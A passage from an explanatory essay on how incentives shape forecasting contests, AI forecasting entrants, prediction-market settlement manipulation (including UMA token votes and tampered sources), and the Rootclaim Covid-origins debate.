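| Prize by lottery | 10% chance | 8.4% chance |

The lottery rewards honest forecasts but is poor at picking the best forecaster. With ten forecasters and a single question, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 20% chance of winning the prize. Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for every question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest forecasting is still the best strategy if the questions are independent, and with enough questions the best forecaster almost certainly wins.

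But "enough" may be a very large number. If one of 100 entrants is always right and the other 99 are always wrong, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has just under a 1% chance. One of the 99 could easily lead for a long time by luck.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) showed in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that the required number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of forecasters, not roughly with its square as in the original proof. For 100 forecasters, a tolerance of 0.1 in average squared error and 95% confidence, the old formula gives about 18 million questions and the new one about 440,000. The tolerance is generous, since a winner who was 30 percentage points off on every question would be acceptable even if a perfect forecaster had entered. If everyone were honest,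 about 1,500 questions would be enough to pick such a winner by the best total score. These are worst-case guarantees, so many real contests would need fewer questions, but few could ask anywhere near 440,000.

Frongillo and colleagues get close to the lower number by allowing a little dishonesty. Their contest also draws the winner at random, but the odds depend on total scores and change smoothly with them. No single answer can then have much effect on who wins, and forecasters hurt their own chances if they report anything more than a small distance from their beliefs, whatever the others do. The number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters.

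Monroe and colleagues report that contests rarely use either design. It is hard to persuade entrants to accept a lottery, because someone with the best score may lose to someone with a worse one. A lottery also doesn't remove the value of a reputation. If the scores are public, a forecaster may accept a smaller chance of the prize in return for a better chance of getting the top score. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, though the organisers might then have to offer more money. They also suggest paying groups for their collective accuracy, which would give members a reason to share information.

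### Forecasters who want to be hired

A professional forecaster's main reward is often the next job. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) models a politician who watches a forecaster make predictions during one election and then decides whether to hire him for the next. The forecaster learns more as the election approaches. A good forecaster receives more accurate information than a bad one, but both want the job.

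If the politician could see the forecaster's private signals, she would look at their consistency as well as their accuracy, because accurate signals tend to agree with one another. But she sees only what he tells her, so if she rewards consistency, a bad forecaster can repeat his first prediction all year and hide every change of mind.

Deb and colleagues prove that the best rule without randomness is to ask for one prediction, at a well-chosen time, and hire the forecaster only if it comes true. He then has no reason to name the outcome he thinks less likely. An early prediction rests on too little information, while by the end even a bad forecaster has a good idea of who will win. Suppose a good forecaster's signals are each right 80% of the time and a bad one's 60%. After five signals, their predictions are right 94% and 68% of the time, and after 25, almost 100% and 85%. The gap is widest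 after five signals, so the politician should ask then and ignore anything the forecaster says later.

This way, she learns only which outcome he considers more likely, not how confident he is, and a bad forecaster still passes 68% of the time. The result also assumes the event has only two possible outcomes.

### AI entrants in 2026

AI systems now compete in these contests, and their developers have more to gain than the prizes. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers developers $175,000 a year, mostly through a $50,000 tournament every four months. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a contest open to humans and machines. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

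One of these, FutureSearch, came fifth. It had made about $6,000 since June by betting on a prediction market, more than the entire prize pool for human entrants. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest to buy such forecasts, and that another start-up, Mantic, has worked for a large American company and the British government. For these firms, a high rank is advertising. Customers and journalists notice who came first, so even a contest that divides its money in proportion to points may in effect have a large prize for the winner. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes such wins as more like exhibition results than rigorous head-to-head tests.

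There is no clear evidence that developers distort their systems' forecasts to win. They can improve their odds more easily by entering several versions. In the example with ten forecasters, a person with two entries could say 100% with one and 0% with the other and be certain to win. Two entries guarantee a win only when there is a single question, since covering every combination of outcomes takes 32 entries for five questions and over a thousand for ten. In a long contest, extra versions help mainly by giving the developer more chances to be lucky.

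Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 AI entrants and 297 scored questions, gives some idea of how much luck matters. The average scores of the top ten ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 points, with 95% confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If a developer entered five equally good versions of a system and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 2.5 points above its true level, close to the 2.9-point gap between first and fourth place. But versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the gain would fall to about 1.1 points, which could still decide a close contest.

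The results don't show that extra entries changed the winner. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 systems, mainly to compare models, and none of its systems reached the top ten. Eleven of them differed only in how they searched for information, and their scores were too close to tell apart. Preseen's two entries came second and fifth with almost identical averages of 18.3 points. The second-place entry answered about 290 questions and the fifth-place entry about 228, so the difference in rank came from the number of questions answered rather than accuracy. If Preseen had submitted only the lower-ranked entry, it would have finished fourth.

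Organisers could remove most of the advantage by asking each developer to name one official entry before the first question closes. They could still score the other versions for research, as Metaculus does with its own.

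## Prediction markets and the sources that settle them

In a prediction market, forecasters trade with one another instead of competing for a prize. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so if she buys it for 62 cents from someone who thinks the event is 50% likely, both expect to profit. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance. Readers take a price of 66 cents to mean a 66% chance, but this is only approximate, because traders also care about fees, risk and how long their money is tied up.

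Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) report in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that monthly trading on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026.

Every contract needs a settlement source, which is the report, map, instrument or vote that decides which side gets paid. A manipulator can try to move the price or change the settlement. Moving the price misleads people who use it as a forecast, but the manipulator usually loses money to better-informed traders. Changing the settlement makes money for the manipulator, and those traders can't undo it by trading.

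### Moving the price

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) mentions politicians who bet on themselves to raise the price and make their chances look better. In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested in a laboratory whether such manipulation works. Each trader got a clue that ruled out one possible value of an asset, so the traders could work out the value only by combining their clues. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus if the price was high. Those traders bid more, but the others expected this and adjusted their offers, and prices were as accurate as in sessions without the bonus.

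Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulators can even improve a forecast. Suppose a contract trades at 61 cents, and it takes $300 of research to find out that it is really worth 60. A trader who does the research and sells 10,000 contracts expects to make only $100 on the sale, so the research isn't worth doing. If a manipulator offers to buy 10,000 contracts at 70 cents, the trader expects to make $1,000 instead. The manipulator's losses therefore pay for other traders' research. In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders allow for the price they expect the manipulator to aim for, so only the unpredictable part of that target affects the market price.

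The laboratory evidence is less solid than this argument. The 2006 experiment built on a design from a 1988 study. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) largely failed to replicate that study's key findings with a larger sample, although markets with a somewhat different design did combine traders' information well. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), by Deck, Lin and Porter, found that well-funded manipulators in the laboratory could mislead people who relied on the price. Porter had also worked on the more reassuring 2006 experiment.

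Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money that they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and lowered it by 5 points in the second, and they placed no bets in the third. This created a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered prices. The gap shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of the change in two months.

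Their explanation is that traders learn from the price. Someone who would have said 50% sees a price of 55%, assumes other people know something, and raises her estimate. Prices recovered more quickly in markets with more traders or more comments, and on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find a second opinion. An earlier experimenter who placed and then cancelled large bets on racehorses found that their effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

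Most of the Manifold markets were small. They had 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any in which a 5-point move would have cost more than $2 at the rate for donations. Correcting a pricing error in such a market earns almost nothing, so Hanson and Oprea's argument gives little reason to expect anyone to do it. A follow-up on Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars had broadly similar results. The experiment is weak evidence about a presidential election market with millions of dollars in it, but it gives some reason to be careful with a price that a few dozen people have set on an obscure question.

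Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when no manipulation occurs. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that people playing managers in an experiment made worse decisions when they suspected manipulation, because they ignored informative prices.

### When traders expect a false settlement

As with the bets on Hanson's historians, traders who expect a false settlement will bet on it instead of correcting the price.

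Let q be the probability that an event happens, u the probability of a "yes" settlement if it doesn't, and v the probability of a "no" settlement if it does. The contract is then worth

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u.

If an event is 10% likely, and there is a 20% chance that the source will report it even if it doesn't happen, the contract is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28 cents. A trader who knows this will buy at 15 cents even though she thinks the event is only 10% likely. Such buying pushes the price toward 28 cents, which accurately forecasts the settlement but greatly overstates the chance of the event.

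Manipulating the source can also be more profitable than manipulating the price. Someone who buys 10,000 contracts at 10 cents pays $1,000. If she only pushes the price up, she will probably lose most of her money when the contracts settle at zero. If she gets the source to report "yes", she receives $10,000 at the expense of the people who correctly bet on "no". Being right about the event doesn't help them unless they can convince whoever decides the settlement.

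### Votes by token holders

Polymarket's international platform leaves disputed settlements to UMA, a system in which people vote with a cryptocurrency of the same name. UMA's *FAQs* describe the procedure. Anyone who proposes an answer posts a bond, which they lose if the answer is wrong. Others then have a fixed period, usually between two hours and two days, to challenge it by posting their own bond. An unchallenged answer stands. On Polymarket, it takes two challenges to trigger a vote.

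Token holders who have staked their tokens, or locked them up in order to vote, submit sealed votes over one day and reveal them over the next. Each token gives one vote. An answer wins if at least 5 million tokens are voted and 65% of the staked tokens are cast for it. Otherwise, the question goes to another round. Stakers who vote for a losing answer or miss the vote lose about 0.1% of their stake, which is divided among those who voted for the winning answer.

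Like the picture-labelling game, UMA pays people for agreeing with one another, which works only if voters expect the others to choose the true answer. Someone who believes the true answer is "yes" but sees an 80% chance that "no" will win expects to lose 0.08% of her stake by voting honestly and 0.02% by voting falsely. The votes are secret, but voters debate beforehand on a public chat server.

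A dispute in March 2026 suggests how much these expectations matter. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for Barron's, describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. When a voter with about 10% of the votes announced a "yes" on the chat server, the price rose as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had talked. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as "no".

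They may have switched because they accepted Polymarket's reading of the rules, which would be reasonable, or because they now expected everyone else to switch, and the votes would look the same either way. Trading also continues during a vote, so a large holder could buy contracts, announce a vote, and sell at the higher price without winning the vote. There is no evidence that this voter did so.

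The most notorious vote was in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. UMA's voters settled it as "yes", although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. One holder cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket said the result went against its own clarification of the rules, but it didn't refund the losers. The public voting record shows this concentration but not why the holder voted "yes", and it remains unproven that this was a deliberate attempt to win bets. Other voters must have agreed or followed, because a quarter of the votes wasn't enough to win alone.

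Polymarket has sometimes been more willing to intervene. In 2024, people bet more than $1 million on whether Barron Trump had helped create a cryptocurrency token. UMA's voters found too little evidence that he had, but DL News reported that Polymarket objected and promised its own solution. Devor also describes a case in which Polymarket refunded traders after disagreeing with a vote. Traders in a disputed market therefore have to predict how UMA's voters will decide and how Polymarket will respond, as well as the event itself.

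### Voters who have bet on the answer

A Wall Street Journal analysis in May 2026 linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. It also found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one dispute in five, and that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes (summarised in Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*).

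Devor found more conflicts of interest than the Journal did. In a random sample of 50 markets settled by vote over four months, 36 had voters with active bets on them, and all of those voters chose the side they had bet on. Chance alone can't explain the difference, because 36 out of 50 implies a true share between 58% and 83%. The two newspapers probably looked at different periods or used different methods to match voters with accounts.

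Voting the way they had bet doesn't prove that people were dishonest, since someone who honestly believes the answer is "yes" will want to bet on "yes" and vote for it too. Identifying false votes would require disputes with a clear right answer, and those seldom reach a vote. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. That is a good answer about those 36 markets, but a weaker one about a system in which ten wallets usually hold most of the votes.

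One voter who admitted to regularly voting on markets in which he had bets defended the practice. A group of UMA voters had removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, since few people without a bet will study the rules of a contract on troop movements in Lebanon. But traders could contribute what they know without voting, just as the two parties in a court case find the evidence and argue about it while somebody else decides.

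Polymarket defends itself by saying that disputes are rare and that only 0.21% of its markets went to a vote over twelve months. The share by value is probably much larger. Bloomberg Tax's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* reports that votes in April 2026 decided 230 contracts, which had attracted more than $1 billion in trading. That is about 4% of the $24 billion that Polymarket and Kalshi together traded in a month, although some of the $1 billion dates from earlier months. The number of markets may also be a poor basis for comparison. Polymarket can run 288 contracts a day on whether Bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes, and a price feed settles each one automatically. If Polymarket counts each as a market, adding more of them lowers the percentage without making any vote more reliable.

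### What a false vote costs

Polymarket also told Devor that the penalty creates "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever else a voter may hold. We can check this claim using the size of the penalty and the token's price, which was about 37 cents in mid-July 2026 (Jones, 2026, *UMA (UMA) Price Tops $0.37*).

Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth S and will receive B more from his bets if the false answer wins. Suppose also that the false answer has no chance without his vote and a probability p with it. By voting falsely he gains pB on average, and he pays the penalty of 0.001S only if he loses, which has a probability of 1 − p. The false vote is profitable if

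B > 0.001S × (1 − p)/p.

| Tokens staked | Value of stake | Penalty for a losing vote | Bet needed if p = 1% | Bet needed if p = 10% | Bet needed if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $3,700 | $3.70 | $366 | $33 | $3.70 |
| 1 million | $370,000 | $370 | $36,600 | $3,330 | $370 |
| 5 million | $1.85 million | $1,850 | $183,000 | $16,700 | $1,850 |

Someone with 1 million tokens and a 10% chance of swinging the vote would therefore profit from voting falsely with as little as $3,330 at stake. The penalty for voting falsely is no larger than the penalty for missing the vote. At a typical staking reward of 17% a year, the voter earns it back in about two days. These figures leave out the winners' share of other people's penalties, which would raise the thresholds slightly.

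A voter who is certain to swing the result pays no penalty, because only the losing side is penalized, even if it voted truthfully. After a successful false vote, the honest voters pay the dishonest ones. The penalty's dollar value has also fallen with the price of the token. In February 2021, when the token reached $33.77, 0.1% of a million tokens was worth almost $34,000.

UMA acknowledges that the penalty is small and says that its real security comes from the value of the token. Stakes are locked for a week, so if voters corrupt a result, their tokens would lose value before they could sell them. This deters large holders much more than small ones. Someone with 1 million tokens who stands to gain $100,000 from a false result would lose money overall if the token fell by more than 27%. But someone with 10,000 tokens and a $10,000 bet profits if the false answer wins, even if the token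 becomes worthless. One such voter can't do much to change a result, but many together might.

The token's price will also fall only if buyers conclude that the vote was corrupt, which is hard to establish when the question was ambiguous. Polymarket kept using UMA after the minerals vote. There were 354 votes on its markets in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

UMA adds that an attacker would have to buy 65% of all tokens, which would cost far more than any possible gain. Devor put the value of all tokens at about $46 million in May 2026, so 65% would have cost around $30 million, and probably more because large purchases would raise the price. But the attacker would still own the tokens afterwards, so the attack would cost only what they lose in value. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy’s May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA’s Token-Voting Oracle* (2026)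 mentions a disputed 2025 market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit, which had $237 million in trading. Trading volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands, so nobody could have won that whole amount. Still, the largest disputes may now be large enough to be worth an attack, and a few big holders who already own most of the votes wouldn't need to buy more.

### A map, a reporter and a thermometer

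Most contracts never reach a vote, because their settlement source gives a clear result. Three incidents suggest that bettors may then try to influence the source.

The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine, and Polymarket used it to settle bets on whether Russia had captured particular towns. One such market, on the town of Myrnohrad, was due to settle on the night of 15 to 16 November 2025. That night, the map showed a false Russian advance there that had disappeared by the morning. The institute said that it had removed the edit, which was unauthorised. It did not say that the person who made the edit had a bet or was working for someone who did.

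In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket bets on whether Iran had struck Israel that day depended on his report, because intercepted missiles didn't count under the rules. Strangers asked Fabian to change the report to say that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen, and some threatened to kill him when he refused. He left the report unchanged, published the messages and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The purpose of the threats is well documented because the messages referred to the bets, but the police and the courts must determine who sent them.

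The third incident took place in Paris, where people bet on the day's highest temperature. On two days in April 2026, the official sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport recorded sudden jumps of several degrees that nearby stations didn't show, and bets on unusually high readings paid out. The national weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police, alleging that someone had tampered with its equipment, but the readings alone can't show whether someone warmed the sensor or it malfunctioned. Polymarket moved its Paris bets to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget.

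If the suspicions are correct, these were all attempts to manipulate the sources that settle bets, but they required very different kinds of access. Only someone able to edit the map could change it, whereas anyone can write to a reporter, and a person with a lighter may be able to reach a thermometer beside an airfield. The institute, Fabian and Météo-France had not agreed to settle anyone's bets. They published their information for people who wanted to know about a war or the weather, and had no reason to protect it against gamblers. A false report also harms those readers, such as pilots who need the temperature at the airport or people with relatives near the front line.

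### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

The best statistical evidence of settlement manipulation comes from contracts settled by the price of Bitcoin, which anyone with enough money can legally influence, at least through ordinary trading. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level.

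Dai and colleagues looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net orders in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was still close to even, when a push is most likely to decide the result. Within ten seconds of settlement, about a quarter of the price change in these windows had reversed. A reversal is expected after a temporary push but not after a price change caused by real news.

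Dai and colleagues then singled out the tenth of windows, about 1,600, with the most unusual burst of trading at the end. When an outcome in this group had been 90% to 100% certain just before the close and the burst went against it, that outcome lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. The 821 accounts they identify as manipulators made $8.2 million in these windows over two months, and small traders lost $7.6 million.

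The profit figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Dai and colleagues selected the 821 accounts, out of 243,000, because they had made money in the suspicious windows, so some of their owners must have just been lucky. Real news in the last seconds could also cause a large burst of trading and overturn near-certain bets, which would fit with the fact that most of the price change had not reversed ten seconds later. But there is no reason to expect news to cluster at the end of every fifth minute, or to do so more often after Polymarket launches a contract. The timing is hard to explain unless some people were trading to influence the settlement.

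After press reports about the study in July 2026, Polymarket announced that it would settle the contract on an average price, and from 14 August it used the average over the final 60 seconds. Under this rule, a push that raises the price by $60 for ten seconds raises the average by only $10. Most of the signs of manipulation disappeared, and the remaining bursts of trading no longer changed who won. A group of 921 accounts, chosen in the same way as before, made $7.4 million in suspicious windows in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Accounts that had won by luck would also have stopped winning, so the change in trading patterns is again stronger evidence of manipulation than the drop in profits.

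A longer contract seems to help too. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which used the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, orders rose only about 7% at the close, with no detectable effect on the price. Bitcoin has more time to move away from the starting price in fifteen minutes, so a small push at the end is less likely to change the outcome.

### Making settlement harder to corrupt

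Averaging works for Bitcoin because manipulators have to pay for every second in which they hold the price up. It would also help with a thermometer, if contracts used the average over an hour instead of the highest reading of the day. It would help less with a map, because a false edit takes no more effort to leave in place for an hour than for a minute, although someone is more likely to notice it in an hour.

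For maps, waiting is a better solution. The institute's staff removed the false edit within hours, so a rule that ignored changes until the next day's edition would have prevented a wrong payment. A note marking recent changes as provisional would also work if the contract excluded provisional changes. Traders dislike waiting for their money, but a day's delay is short for a market that has been open for weeks.

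Using several sources helps if they are independent, as with Hanson's groups of historians. For example, a contract could pay out only if thermometers at two airports agree to within a degree. Moving the Paris bets to Le Bourget replaced one exposed sensor with another, so it mainly protected against anyone who had already found a way to tamper with the first. Limiting the size of bets would deter more kinds of tampering, because nobody would threaten a reporter or drive to an airport to win $50, but bettors could get around the limit by using several anonymous accounts.

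UMA has restricted who may propose a settlement. A July 2025 proposal on its forum introduced a managed version of the system in which only approved participants can do so. This reduces the number of careless and premature proposals, and therefore of disputes, but the same token holders still decide the remaining disputes by vote. Excluding voters who have bets would address the conflict of interest more directly, but the accounts are anonymous, and a trader can vote with one and bet with another.

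Polymarket announced a larger overhaul on 5 October 2026. According to CoinGape's *Polymarket Unveils Protocol V2*, Polymarket tentatively planned to move new markets to the rebuilt system on 2 November. The system lets markets use different settlement methods, starting with UMA's method and price feeds from the company Chainlink. That should make it easier to settle questions with numerical answers without a vote. The system doesn't require two methods to agree, and questions such as whether an army has "invaded" will still need human judgment.

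The main alternative is for the platform to settle contracts itself. Kalshi does this for all its contracts and told Devor that it avoids disputes by wording the contracts carefully. Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA either. A company can be held to account in ways anonymous voters can't, and it loses customers if it becomes known for unfair rulings. But it can make mistakes, and its traders depend on a judge that also earns money from the market. Neither arrangement protects against a false map or a heated thermometer, because the company and the voters rely on the same sources.

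American law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In a 2026 advisory, the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, repeated that this requirement covers event contracts. Dai and colleagues argue that very short contracts on asset prices are exactly what the rule was meant to prevent. But in April and July 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved similar products, yes-or-no options on stock indexes, at two large exchanges, reasoning in part that they could be useful to investors. Kalshi added fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August. In October, CoinGape reported that the CFTC had allowed Polymarket to operate as an American exchange, while its broader investigation of the company remained open.

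## Public debates and crowd fact-checks

No simple measurement can settle how Covid-19 began or whether a politician's post misleads readers, so people often put such questions to a panel that hears both sides or to a vote among volunteers. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is good evidence of the truth.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. It assumes that all the jurors have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each juror's chance is below 50%, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

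With 11 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. Suppose an interested party has a 30% chance of misleading all the jurors together, for example by planting a false document in the evidence. The majority is right only if this fails, so its accuracy falls to 0.7 × 75%, or about 53%.

| Number of jurors | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if there is a 30% chance that all are misled |
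|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 42% |
| 3 | 65% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% |
| 101 | 98% | 69% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 70% |

However many people vote, the last column never rises above 70%, because extra jurors are no help against a source that misleads them all.

Discussion makes jurors' errors less independent, but it can still make the group more accurate. If hearing the arguments raises each juror's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the group will be right 80% of the time even if its members always vote together. That is better than a majority vote of 11 independent jurors who heard nothing. A debate is therefore useful if the arguments improve the group's accuracy by more than the shared errors reduce it, which depends on whether the better debater is usually right.

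### The Rootclaim debate

Saar Wilf, an entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to apply Bayesian reasoning to disputed questions. Its analysts start with the odds between two explanations and multiply them by a factor for each piece of evidence. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, including that Covid-19 had probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, accepted the bet and argued that the virus had spread to people from animals at a Wuhan market.

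*Practically-A-Book Review* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how the two men advertised for judges on a forum for his readers. They agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, regardless of who won. Unlike many of the voters who settle Polymarket's disputes, the judges had no bet on the answer. Alexander held the stakes for a fee of $1,000.

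The debate took place by video in three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides presented arguments and then answered questions from the judges and each other. The recordings last about 15 hours.

Much of the argument was about the early cases around the market. Miller said a laboratory leak could have surfaced anywhere in the city, so surfacing at a market that sold wild animals would be an extraordinary coincidence. Wilf replied that a crowded, badly ventilated market could amplify an infection that someone had brought in, and that doctors had found cases there because they were looking there.

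The judges wrote separate decisions, and each could have declared a draw. In early 2024 both decided for Miller. Stansifer explained his reasons in 30,000 words and van Treuren in 10,000. Both also calculated the odds in favor of a natural origin. *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), Alexander's follow-up post, lists these as roughly 1,300 to 1 and 300 to 1. But neither judge relied mainly on the calculation. Stansifer doubted that the method was appropriate, and van Treuren was relieved when the result matched the conclusion he had reached intuitively.

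Before the debate, Miller thought each judge had an 80% chance of siding with him. He would lose the bet only if both sided with Wilf, and he put the chance of that at 20% squared, or 4%. As he noted, this assumes that the judges' votes are uncorrelated. But both would watch the same debate, and his greatest fear was that he would be too nervous to sleep the night before and would then perform badly, which would have hurt him with both judges. If they were certain to vote alike, his risk of losing was 20%.

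The same uncertainty affects anyone who uses the verdict as evidence. Suppose each of the two judges is right 80% of the time, and a reader starts out undecided. If the judges' errors are independent, they are 16 times as likely to agree on a right verdict as on a wrong one (0.64 against 0.04), so the reader should be 94% confident in a verdict they agree on. If they always vote together, the second vote adds nothing, and the reader should be only 80% confident.

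### Who relied on the verdict

Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, at first gave Wilf a 70% chance of winning the debate. As the recordings came out, the price moved towards Miller, though Alexander thinks hints from the participants' behaviour caused some of the later movement. A separate market on whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory moved much less, from about 70% to 60%. Perhaps traders thought Miller was a great debater who might still be wrong, or most traders in the second market never watched the debate.

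Alexander went from undecided to 90% confident in a natural origin. Around the same time, a group of superforecasters at Good Judgment studied the question and reached 75%, and they listed the debate among ten sources they found especially interesting. Other people then relied on Alexander. *What do the smartest people think?*, a post on the economics blog The Money Illusion, treats his conclusion as a sign of what an exceptionally good analyst finds in the evidence. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman disputes Alexander's analysis and complains that some devoted followers consider him the most reliable source on the subject.

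The opinions of the judges, the superforecasters and Alexander are not independent, because if Miller misled the judges, the same arguments may have misled everyone else who watched. A survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists also favoured a natural origin. It is more useful as a second opinion because it had no connection with the debate, although Alexander mentions possible problems with it.

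The forecasters' opinion later settled a much larger bet. Alexander revealed in *Open Thread 446* (2026) that he had won $250,000 by betting that new evidence over two years would not lead superforecasters to favour a laboratory leak. Miller won a similar amount. Alexander had kept the terms quiet to avoid biasing the result. He wrote that he bet partly on the merits of the case, but at least as much on his belief that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event and that people rarely change their minds without it. Someone who believed in a laboratory leak could have taken the same side for the second reason. Like the forecasters who predicted Samantha's scores, Alexander was paid for predicting a judgment about the virus.

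### The loser's objections

Wilf respected the judges but thought they were wrong, and after the debate Rootclaim raised its probability of a laboratory leak. He complained, among other things, that the format favoured Miller's talents. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. But he thought Miller had won a series of small disputes while the judges lost sight of the larger picture. For future debates, Wilf wanted written arguments and more frequent checks on what the judges were thinking.

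Alexander supports both changes but doubts that they would have altered the outcome. He thinks that Wilf never managed to explain what the larger picture was, and that Miller's evidence withstood questioning while Wilf's did not. Wilf replies that Alexander never worked through Rootclaim's analysis in detail.

How much this matters depends on how often Miller would have won if he had been wrong. If a debater wins 90% of the time when he is right and 30% when he is wrong, a win should leave a previously undecided listener 75% confident that he is right. If he is so skilled that he wins 60% of the time even when he is wrong, a win should leave the listener only 60% confident. AI researchers who want to train systems through debate face the same problem.

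Some of Miller's preparation gave the judges better information. For example, he traced reports of supposed early cases to their sources. His fluency may have persuaded the judges without informing them, but the prize rewarded both the research and the fluency. Miller thought the bet was a rare chance to earn money by refuting a theory, since bloggers could make a good living by promoting one.

Wilf (2024) also says, in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, that Rootclaim avoided extreme probabilities to allow for its own mistakes, while Miller did not. He argues that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides, they ended up with some average of the two estimates, which favoured whoever had exaggerated.

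Wilf gave the virus's furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it enter human cells, odds of only 20 to 1 in favor of a laboratory origin. He said he could have claimed a million to one. Miller gave the cases at the market odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of a natural origin. A judge who accepted both figures and ignored everything else would get 500 to 1 for a natural origin. If Wilf had claimed a million to one, the same judge would get 100 to 1 for a laboratory origin. Exaggeration would then help a debater, as it helps a forecaster in a contest with a single prize.

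But the judges said that they did not base their verdicts on the numbers. Miller also produced his most extreme figure, odds of more than 10²⁴ to 1, to mock Wilf and not as a serious estimate. Wilf had said during the debate that the odds would be 700 million to 1 without allowing for human error. Alexander apologised in his follow-up post for presenting Miller's figure badly.

Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they independently reach similar answers. Six people, including both contestants and both judges, had calculated odds on the origin of Covid-19, and their results spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Even the four who had no side in the debate differed by a factor of about 50. Wide disagreement among the trained analysts would show that the answer depends on who does the calculation, though agreement wouldn't prove them right, because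 they could all have learned the same mistake. Rootclaim replied that such a test would not convince a wide audience, though it had no better idea.

Alexander would trust another debate with participants and judges of this quality, but not every public challenge to "prove me wrong". The Institute for Historical Review, a group of Holocaust deniers, once offered $50,000 for proof that the Holocaust had happened. It rejected the testimony of an Auschwitz survivor, who had to sue to get the money. A prize that nobody has won is not evidence for the challenger's view if the challenger is also the judge. But independent judges can be hard to find. Wilf and Steve Kirsch, an opponent of vaccines, spent a year trying to agree on judges for a similar debate. Alexander also points out that anyone still undecided about, say, whether the Earth is flat is probably not a good judge of the question.

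### Fact-checks that both sides find helpful

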